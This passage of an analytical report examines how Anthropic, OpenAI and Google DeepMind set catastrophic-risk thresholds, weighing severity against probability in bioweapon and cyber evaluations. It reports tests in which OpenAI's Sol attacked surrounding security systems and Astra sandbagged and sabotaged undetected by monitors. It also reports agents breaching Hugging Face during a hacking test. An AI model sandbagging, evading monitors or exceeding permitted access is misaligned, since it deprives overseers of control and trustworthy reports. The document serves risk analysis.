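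Both thresholds are defined by a model's abilities. Potential damage only determines which weapons count, and neither threshold includes a probability. A novel weapon counts if its consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Anthropic gives no figure for known weapons. It has dropped the minimum figures that were in its 2023 policy and now refers generally to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

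Severity influenced Anthropic's priorities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic put biological weapons with pandemic potential ahead of chemical weapons. It reasoned that an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It considered the expected harm from biological weapons substantial even if attempts were rare, but didn't put numbers on this tail risk.

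### Acting without a clear answer

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The most important protections are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with such a weapon.

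Opus 4's test results were close to the threshold for stronger protections. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while people who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 Anthropic had set as the level for stronger protections. Across the margin of error, the uplift would range from about 2.0 to 3.0. All the participants made critical errors. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.7 times, and Anthropic left it under lighter protections.

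Activating the safeguards with a score below 2.8 was reasonable if the possible harm was large enough, since the break-even probability falls as severity rises. Anthropic later stopped running this trial on its most capable models. It now compares models on automated tests and gives the stronger protections to any that is at least as capable as Opus 4. The February report still listed Opus 4's uplift figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Another trial would do little to help decide whether safeguards are due, but someone estimating expected harm would want to know how far uplift had risen since Opus 4. This particular trial could not have shown a large rise, because a perfect score would be only four times the control group's 25%.

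In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its quick tests could establish neither low risk nor high risk, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". The Risk Report therefore concluded that the protected models "potentially do meet" the first threshold. Anthropic was unsure because it didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and because its tests used harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones. Experts also disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

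When a result on the first threshold is unclear, Anthropic therefore acts as if the model had crossed it. This protects against wrongly concluding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, but the safeguards are the same however likely it is that the model has.

### The trial with 153 novices

The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly empirical. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments give false comfort when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence came from conversations with the models, so it did not show whether a beginner could carry out the instructions.

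Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no protocols or help from staff, and could try each task as often as they liked.

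Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results leaned towards a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Its members also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any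 single AI model.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on average novices in mid-2025, because a jump in completion from 7% to 50% would have been obvious. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a confidence interval from the same counts that runs from 10 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 7 in the AI group's.

The trial provides much less evidence about rare catastrophes. Even if none of the 77 people had succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%. A trial of this size couldn't detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which among 20 million people would mean 20,000 more who could do the work. The people who matter most may also be unusually able or persistent, and the average over volunteers reveals little about them. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many an epidemic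 would kill, so a result of "no significant difference" would have been the same whether the worst outcome was a thousand deaths or a billion.

The results also come from models several generations behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published six months later.

### A new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic revised its second threshold in May 2026, saying the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old wording covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In a second Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic said that its models might provide significant uplift to such attackers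 but did not meet the new threshold.

Under the old wording, that admission would have come close to a "yes", so the finding depended at least partly on the definition as well as on the models. There is a reasonable case for the change, since almost any capable assistant will speed up a team of scientists, and a threshold that every good model crosses can't show which ones need special treatment. But under the new wording, partial help doesn't count. If a model tripled a well-funded team's chance of success without replacing the missing specialist, the expected harm from that team would also triple, and the model could still be under the threshold.

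The July policy requires a model to be more capable before it meets the threshold, but seems to require less severe harm. In February, Anthropic described the threat from novel weapons as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the July policy includes damage comparable to it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will consider only that scenario. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour it even then, because an if-then commitment is valuable for having been agreed beforehand.

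In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the finding on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The February evidence shows why that is hard. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, where people with PhDs scored 0.14, and it passed the upper mark on three of six computational tasks. Yet experts who worked with it for two days mostly found it a fast research assistant that produced few original ideas. Participants in a separate trial still made an average of 5.6 critical errors with its help, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic set for ruling out the higher danger level. If the last missing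 ability is judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, most scores could stay flat while a model went from useful helper to substitute for the expert. Even a few months' delay in noticing that change would be serious, given the scale of damage this threshold covers.

### From test results to expected deaths

A developer that wanted to weigh severity would have to connect test results to a number of deaths. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempted this for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Righetti, then at the research organisation GovAI, multiplied six quantities:

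- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people
- the number of deaths if it did

He estimated these separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, science graduates and everyone else, using past terrorist plots, comparable crimes, interviews and surveys. He then asked what would change if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus by ten percentage points and could help them write a satisfactory attack plan. In a second scenario, AI or other tools also helped find more dangerous viruses. He assumed that nobody would add new safeguards.

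| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI abilities | 0.15% | 2.5 million | 2,000 |
| AI helps make and use known viruses | 1.05% | 2.5 million | 14,000 |
| AI also helps find more dangerous viruses | 1.3% | 10 million | 52,000 |

The last two rows roughly correspond to Anthropic's distinction between known and novel weapons, though Righetti's attackers have less funding than those in Anthropic's second threshold. Between the two rows, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by only about a quarter, while expected deaths nearly quadruple. Asking forecasters only whether an epidemic would kill more than 10,000 people would therefore capture little of the difference.

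The columns don't multiply exactly because Righetti ran many simulations with uncertain inputs and reported the median result. For the second row, 90% of his simulations fell between about 1,200 and 305,000 expected deaths a year. This range is lopsided, so the average is well above the median. If the uncertainty were lognormal with that median and spread, the average would be about 58,000 deaths a year, four times the median. A developer who minimises expected harm should use the average, so Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths, or about $100 billion a year, probably understates the expected harm in his own model.

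Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. Their median for the second row was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range from 550 to 250,000. Their median was close to his, which is some reassurance, but they had read his reasoning first. The least certain input is how many people would try. Righetti estimated about 0.03 per million science graduates per year before any effect from AI, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3 that testing a model cannot narrow.

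*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock as a co-author. The survey asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to 0.4%.

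That fivefold rise is useful to a policymaker, who can compare it with the effect of the safeguards. But the question used a fixed death toll, so the answers don't measure how far deaths might exceed it, which is the gap Taleb complained of. Suppose deaths above 100,000 follow a power law that stops at 8 billion. A 1.5% yearly chance then implies about 3,000 expected deaths a year if the tail index, α, is 2. It implies about 17,000 if α is 1 and 424,000 if α is 0.5.

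### How heavy the tail is

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics of the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. They found an α below 1, and reported that this result held when they randomly altered the death tolls, which are rough guesses for antiquity.

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2021) reanalysed the data and was less sure. He found the record compatible with a power law, but also with a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Simulated lognormal data looked the same as the real data. With so few epidemics on record, both distributions can fit the data yet give very different probabilities for an event ten times worse than any so far.

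*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) used records since 1600 and also found a slowly falling tail. Righetti compared its estimate with others based on modern data or expert forecasts. Excluding one method based only on influenza, most of the averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he also excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average can therefore come from events larger than almost anything on record. In his own simulations, Righetti used an average toll with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, so his headline figures don't depend heavily on the extreme tail.

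Deaths from terrorist attacks have a thinner tail, though still a heavy one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Their power law has an α of about 1.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people, which implies that about one in 25 of those attacks would kill more than 100 people and one in 16,000 more than 10,000. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 during that period, depending largely on which of three curves they fitted to the tail. Since these estimates differ threefold for something that did happen, even with data on thousands of events, estimates for unprecedented events should have wide margins.

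Neither record fits a deliberate epidemic well. The terrorism data are mainly from bombings and shootings, in which the number of victims depends on how many people are nearby. On the terrorism curve, only about one in 10 million attacks that kill at least ten people would kill more than a million. An infectious disease can spread far beyond the place of release, so this estimate is probably too low for a biological attack. The terrorism data do include information about intent that the epidemic record lacks, such as how rarely people attempt mass killing.

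Data on natural epidemics reflect contagion but not an attacker's choice of pathogen. An attacker might pick whatever is easiest to make, which could mean milder outbreaks, or deliberately look for something worse. Forecasters in Righetti's sources, and subject experts especially, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the historical curve implies. Vaccines and faster detection might shorten the tail, while air travel and larger cities might lengthen it. The evidence supports planning for a heavy tail but not any particular value of α for AI-assisted attacks, and the expected harm changes more than a hundredfold across the plausible values.

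Anthropic has begun to quantify this problem. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report said that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. For novel weapons, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor would try to develop one, and a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt would succeed. It estimated a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon, on purpose or by accident. The resulting estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches those figures if there are about ten such actors.

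At $13.8 trillion, the estimate of lost output from COVID-19 quoted earlier, the high end comes to about $28 billion a year and the low end to about $70 million. Weighting the two ends equally gives about $14 billion a year, so the low estimate hardly affects the average. Anthropic also expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, which would multiply all these amounts by at least ten. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chances of an attempt and of accidental release were too low, given the history of state weapons programmes. Anthropic made this objection easier to raise by publishing the steps. The final rating is still a word, "low", and he notes that Anthropic has no strict definition separating it from "very low" or "medium".

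### The classifiers that were off

An estimate of residual risk also depends on whether the safeguards are running. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the classifiers were central to its argument. It expected effective, publicly known ways to defeat them to exist on at most one day in five to ten. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a complete failure of the classifiers would be worse than someone tricking them, and that it expected such failures to be rare.

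At that time, The Next Web reports, the classifiers had been off since May 2025 on the platforms through which contractors gave Anthropic feedback on models. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. Outside vendors screened these contractors, and many of the vendors had no checks that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers covered by the first threshold.

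Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from authorised attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but still raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

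The search was worthwhile, but it was almost certain to find no attempts at misuse. Fifty thousand people over eleven months is about 46,000 person-years. Even at Righetti's rate for biologists with PhDs, 0.3 attempts per million people per year, the chance of an attempt in that group would be about 1.4%. That estimate would change if an attacker took the job to get access, and Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have been hired. Attempts at misuse do happen elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

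The change of rating is easier to justify given how gaps in classifier coverage affect the remaining risk. Suppose the classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests, so that 1% of the original risk remains. If 2% of would-be attackers can reach a model with no classifiers, the remaining risk rises to about 3%. The better the classifiers are, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from places without them. A company that records the safeguard only as present or absent will miss this, because neither option describes coverage like Anthropic's, which was almost complete.

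A smaller failure on the same platforms involved a more capable model. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The expected harm from such a breach depends on the model's ability as well as the number of people involved, so two weeks of access to Mythos Preview could create more expected harm than months of access to a weaker model.

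### Harm above and below the thresholds

Anthropic plans to do more at the second threshold than at the first. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as the existing ones and would apply them to more kinds of request. It also plans to identify the most worrying threats and advise governments on detecting them early. It recommends that the industry adopt defences that would hold against well-funded attackers, though it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. These steps scale with the attacker's skill and resources rather than with the damage. A novice with a known disease could also cause a pandemic, and above the second threshold the policy has no further step for weapons ten or a hundred times worse than COVID-19.

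Below the first threshold, Anthropic considers the risk small enough to do without the classifiers. By its own figures, however, a weaker model without them could contribute more expected harm than a stronger model with them. If the number of successful attacks rose in proportion to scores in the planning trial, Sonnet 4, with its uplift of 1.7 and lighter protections, would add 70% to the risk from people who used it. Opus 4 would add 153% without safeguards, but only about 15% to 31% if its safeguards failed on between one day in ten and one day in five.

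A good counterargument is that a weapon requires every step to work. If a model's advice always contains a fatal error, improving the rest of the plan doesn't make the weapon more likely to work, and a sharp threshold describes the risk better than a proportional rule. The trial can't settle this because participants with either model made critical errors. A developer could learn more by continuing to measure uplift on both sides of the threshold, even after deciding to apply the safeguards.

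Small contributions to risk can also add up across companies. Anthropic's Risk Reports therefore rate both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February, Anthropic gave both the same rating. The second rating helps keep a company from excusing each model because others are just as dangerous. But it is based on the assumption that other developers' safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and industry-wide risk depends heavily on the developers with the weakest safeguards.

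## Tiered thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind sort their models into levels for several kinds of danger. A second level can restore some of the information that a single yes-or-no threshold leaves out, because a more dangerous model gets a stronger response. How much it restores depends on whether the levels correspond to the severity of the harm.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

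In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the criteria from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. These criteria set two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
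| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

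All six definitions describe abilities. OpenAI used severity to help choose the areas. An area qualifies only if the company can describe a plausible way it could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Beyond that minimum, OpenAI gives a rough death toll for only one of the six levels. It expects that a novel biological threat at the Critical level could kill millions.

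OpenAI separates High from Critical by novelty. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing it, with "no ready precedent". But a new kind of attack isn't necessarily more damaging. A novice who used a High model to start an epidemic with a known virus could do far more harm than a hacker who used a Critical model to break into a bank.

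Models at OpenAI's High level need strong security during development. In biology and cybersecurity, they also need safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises in all three areas to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether the threat could kill millions or is one whose size OpenAI doesn't estimate.

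The framework doesn't give the test scores that OpenAI treats as signs of either level. It comes closest to a number for self-improvement, where OpenAI's example of progress in a fifth of the time is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

An earlier version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI removed them because they had no role in its operations, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments. That makes sense if the only purpose of a level is to trigger action. But someone tracking expected harm would want to know that a model had moved from low to medium, even if OpenAI did nothing differently.

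### Three bands with no upper limit

Two thresholds create three bands, and the top band has no upper limit. Suppose a regulator set thresholds at 1,000 and 1 million deaths for the four invented systems discussed earlier. Events above 1 million deaths would account for about a millionth of expected deaths when α is 3, and 3% when α is 1.5. They would account for 57% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 0.5.

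The second threshold helps, because forecasts at two death tolls can distinguish the systems. But death tolls within the top band still differ enormously. The average event in that band would kill about 1.5 million people when α is 3 and 89 million when α is 0.5. A third threshold at 100 million wouldn't solve the problem, because when α is 0.5, most of the expected deaths would come from events above that threshold too.

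This example is generous to OpenAI's design, because the regulator's thresholds at least measure deaths, whereas OpenAI's measure ability.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Only Google DeepMind covered all four dangers they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also had levels for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out means to an end, which a misaligned model could use against the people overseeing it.

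Google DeepMind linked its critical levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but Stelling and colleagues found that the company didn't define the phrase. OpenAI, by contrast, gives a minimum for severe harm in deaths and dollars. Google DeepMind also had only one critical level for each danger outside instrumental reasoning, so a model that had just reached the level was in the same band as one far beyond it.

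Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its framework should address risks "in proportion to their severity", and that the critical levels identify the threats that need its most rigorous governance and safeguards. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it formalised part of this by adding tracked capability levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the new version, a tracked level triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

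Tracked levels should give the company more time to prepare, and they cover some of the harm that a single critical level would miss. But they only divide the range below the critical level. If harm is heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm may come from the largest events above that level, where the new version adds no comparable division.

Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks. The new standard combines the second level of a scale for protecting model weights, developed by the research organisation RAND, with added defences against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The standard therefore depends on who might steal a model, which is relevant to the probability of harm but doesn't measure how much damage the thief could do.

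Google DeepMind's decision process allows more consideration of severity than its list of levels does. The company begins with tests that give early warning that a model is approaching a critical level. It then identifies the risks, analyses the model's abilities more broadly and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. The *Frontier Safety Framework* places the assessment of inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, ahead of the step on reducing it. If two models reached the same critical level for cyberattacks, but one could disrupt a hospital and the other a national power grid, assessors following the principle of proportionality should demand more protection for the second. Outsiders would struggle to check whether they had done so without a figure for severe harm or for acceptable risk.

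### How OpenAI classified Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. By 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, it had paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had also begun monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

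On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might be in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

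Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in the browser, escaped the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the Critical level, which requires success against "many" critical systems. The company described success against a few important ones. A perfect score on ExploitBench also can't show how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test, which someone would need to know to estimate the worst damage the model could do.

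OpenAI handled the uncertainty sensibly by strengthening its protections first and reaching a firm conclusion later, but it never published a probability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models did. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. OpenAI didn't estimate the damage the monitoring would prevent, so outsiders can't tell whether 20% is too much or far too little.

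The company also paused some frontier training for two weeks after an earlier security breach, and held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical finding, because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

One of those safeguards was training Astra to refuse harmful requests. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. The share that got through was therefore 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol, a difference of almost a factor of five. If a successful attempt with Astra could do five times as much damage as one with Sol, expected harm would be about the same. A higher refusal rate alone therefore can't establish that a more capable model is safer. This comparison covers only one layer of protection, since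 both models have further safeguards, such as classifiers.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the lack of failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. It also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. This makes monitoring, one of the main safeguards, less dependable for the more capable model. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

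OpenAI's announcement didn't estimate likely losses in lives or money, so the capability level determined the main response. Severity may have influenced the details somewhat, since OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, which reduced the number of people who could use them to do the most damage.

### Harm below the Critical level

The security breach that led OpenAI to pause training involved a model it had not rated Critical. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company having underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework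 dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer considered it suitable for the systems it was building.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Sol was at the High level, so this in effect adds a threshold between High and Critical. It is an improvement, though OpenAI again defined the threshold by capability. A large number of weaker agents with access to important systems could still create more expected harm than one stronger model in a secure laboratory.

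OpenAI's framework also has a clause that could let small risks accumulate across companies. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

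Whether an increase in risk is meaningful depends on severity. Suppose weaker safeguards would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. That would mean 1.5 more expected deaths a year for the invented system with an α of 3, and about 2,800 with an α of 0.5. Those deaths matter just as much when a competitor is careless, although the competitor's carelessness may limit how much OpenAI can achieve alone.

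### Scores for stated risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI wanted to know whether developers state how much risk they will accept. They graded the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

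Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. OpenAI had the best score for analysing and evaluating risk, at only 28%, and Google DeepMind scored 21%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in this area would reach only 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas.

No developer expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, Meta and the AI company Magic each got 10% on this criterion, the score for barely acknowledging a practice. OpenAI earned it for defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, but it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a lower figure for damage from misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but it didn't state an acceptable probability either. A company could specify both by promising, for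 example, to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills thousands below one in 10,000.

Even a limit on probability multiplied by severity would not distinguish a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths, since both amount to 10 expected deaths. A company that considers a single enormous disaster worse than many smaller ones would need separate limits for different death tolls.

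Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote in their policies, so a careful company with a vague policy could score lower than a careless one with detailed promises. They checked whether a policy included a practice, not whether the practice worked. They also based their criteria on an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-authored the study. Under that framework, companies should state risk tolerance as probability and severity. The low scores show that companies don't follow this advice, but they can't show that the advice is right. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

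Some of the findings are also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed policies that predate the third version of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's tracked levels. They also wrote before August 2026, when Anthropic published its estimated ranges for the risk from novel weapons.

Developers leave out probabilities partly because the evidence is weak. OpenAI tracks only dangers that people couldn't have created with the tools of 2021, so past frequencies are little help. It relies instead on what it calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind considered its misalignment levels exploratory, so it set no limits on acceptable misalignment risk. Cohere excluded self-replicating AI from its policy, partly because it found studies of its likelihood too immature. Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

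These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but companies still have to judge probability. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that calls its safeguards sufficient has already accepted some level of risk. A published range, even one spanning a factor of 100, would show outsiders roughly what that level was and whether it rose over time. It could also expose the company to legal claims, which may be another reason companies prefer to describe risk in words.

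### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies share a series of limits on capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wrote the post with OpenAI. They present human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities.

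Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes compared with people, and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as people's own abilities grow.

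Competition is the strongest reason for companies to share the same limits. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in 2026, and said this put it at a disadvantage because its rivals could continue. If every leading company had to meet the same requirements, each would lose less by waiting. OpenAI would also have less reason to use the clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

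OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity is continuous, it could show how far a model was from a threshold. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In that respect, perplexity is closer to a compute threshold than to OpenAI's current levels.

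The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which is a sensible priority because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. However, the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass the check. Downes considers it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a requirement to prove safety before proceeding would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it, although companies can't break the limit until it has a number.

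## Automated AI research and misalignment in Anthropic's Risk Reports

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits doesn't yet include a number. Anthropic's policy already has one for a related danger, that AI will speed up AI research until safeguards can't keep up. The threshold is a doubled rate of progress, and Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had reached that threshold. For misalignment, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report instead defines risk as expected harm, which a yes-or-no threshold doesn't measure.

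### A threshold for the pace of research

In its July policy, Anthropic describes AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. It is concerned about fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it assesses only AI research, which is easier to measure and is probably the field current models are best suited to. Faster AI research could also bring all the other dangers sooner.

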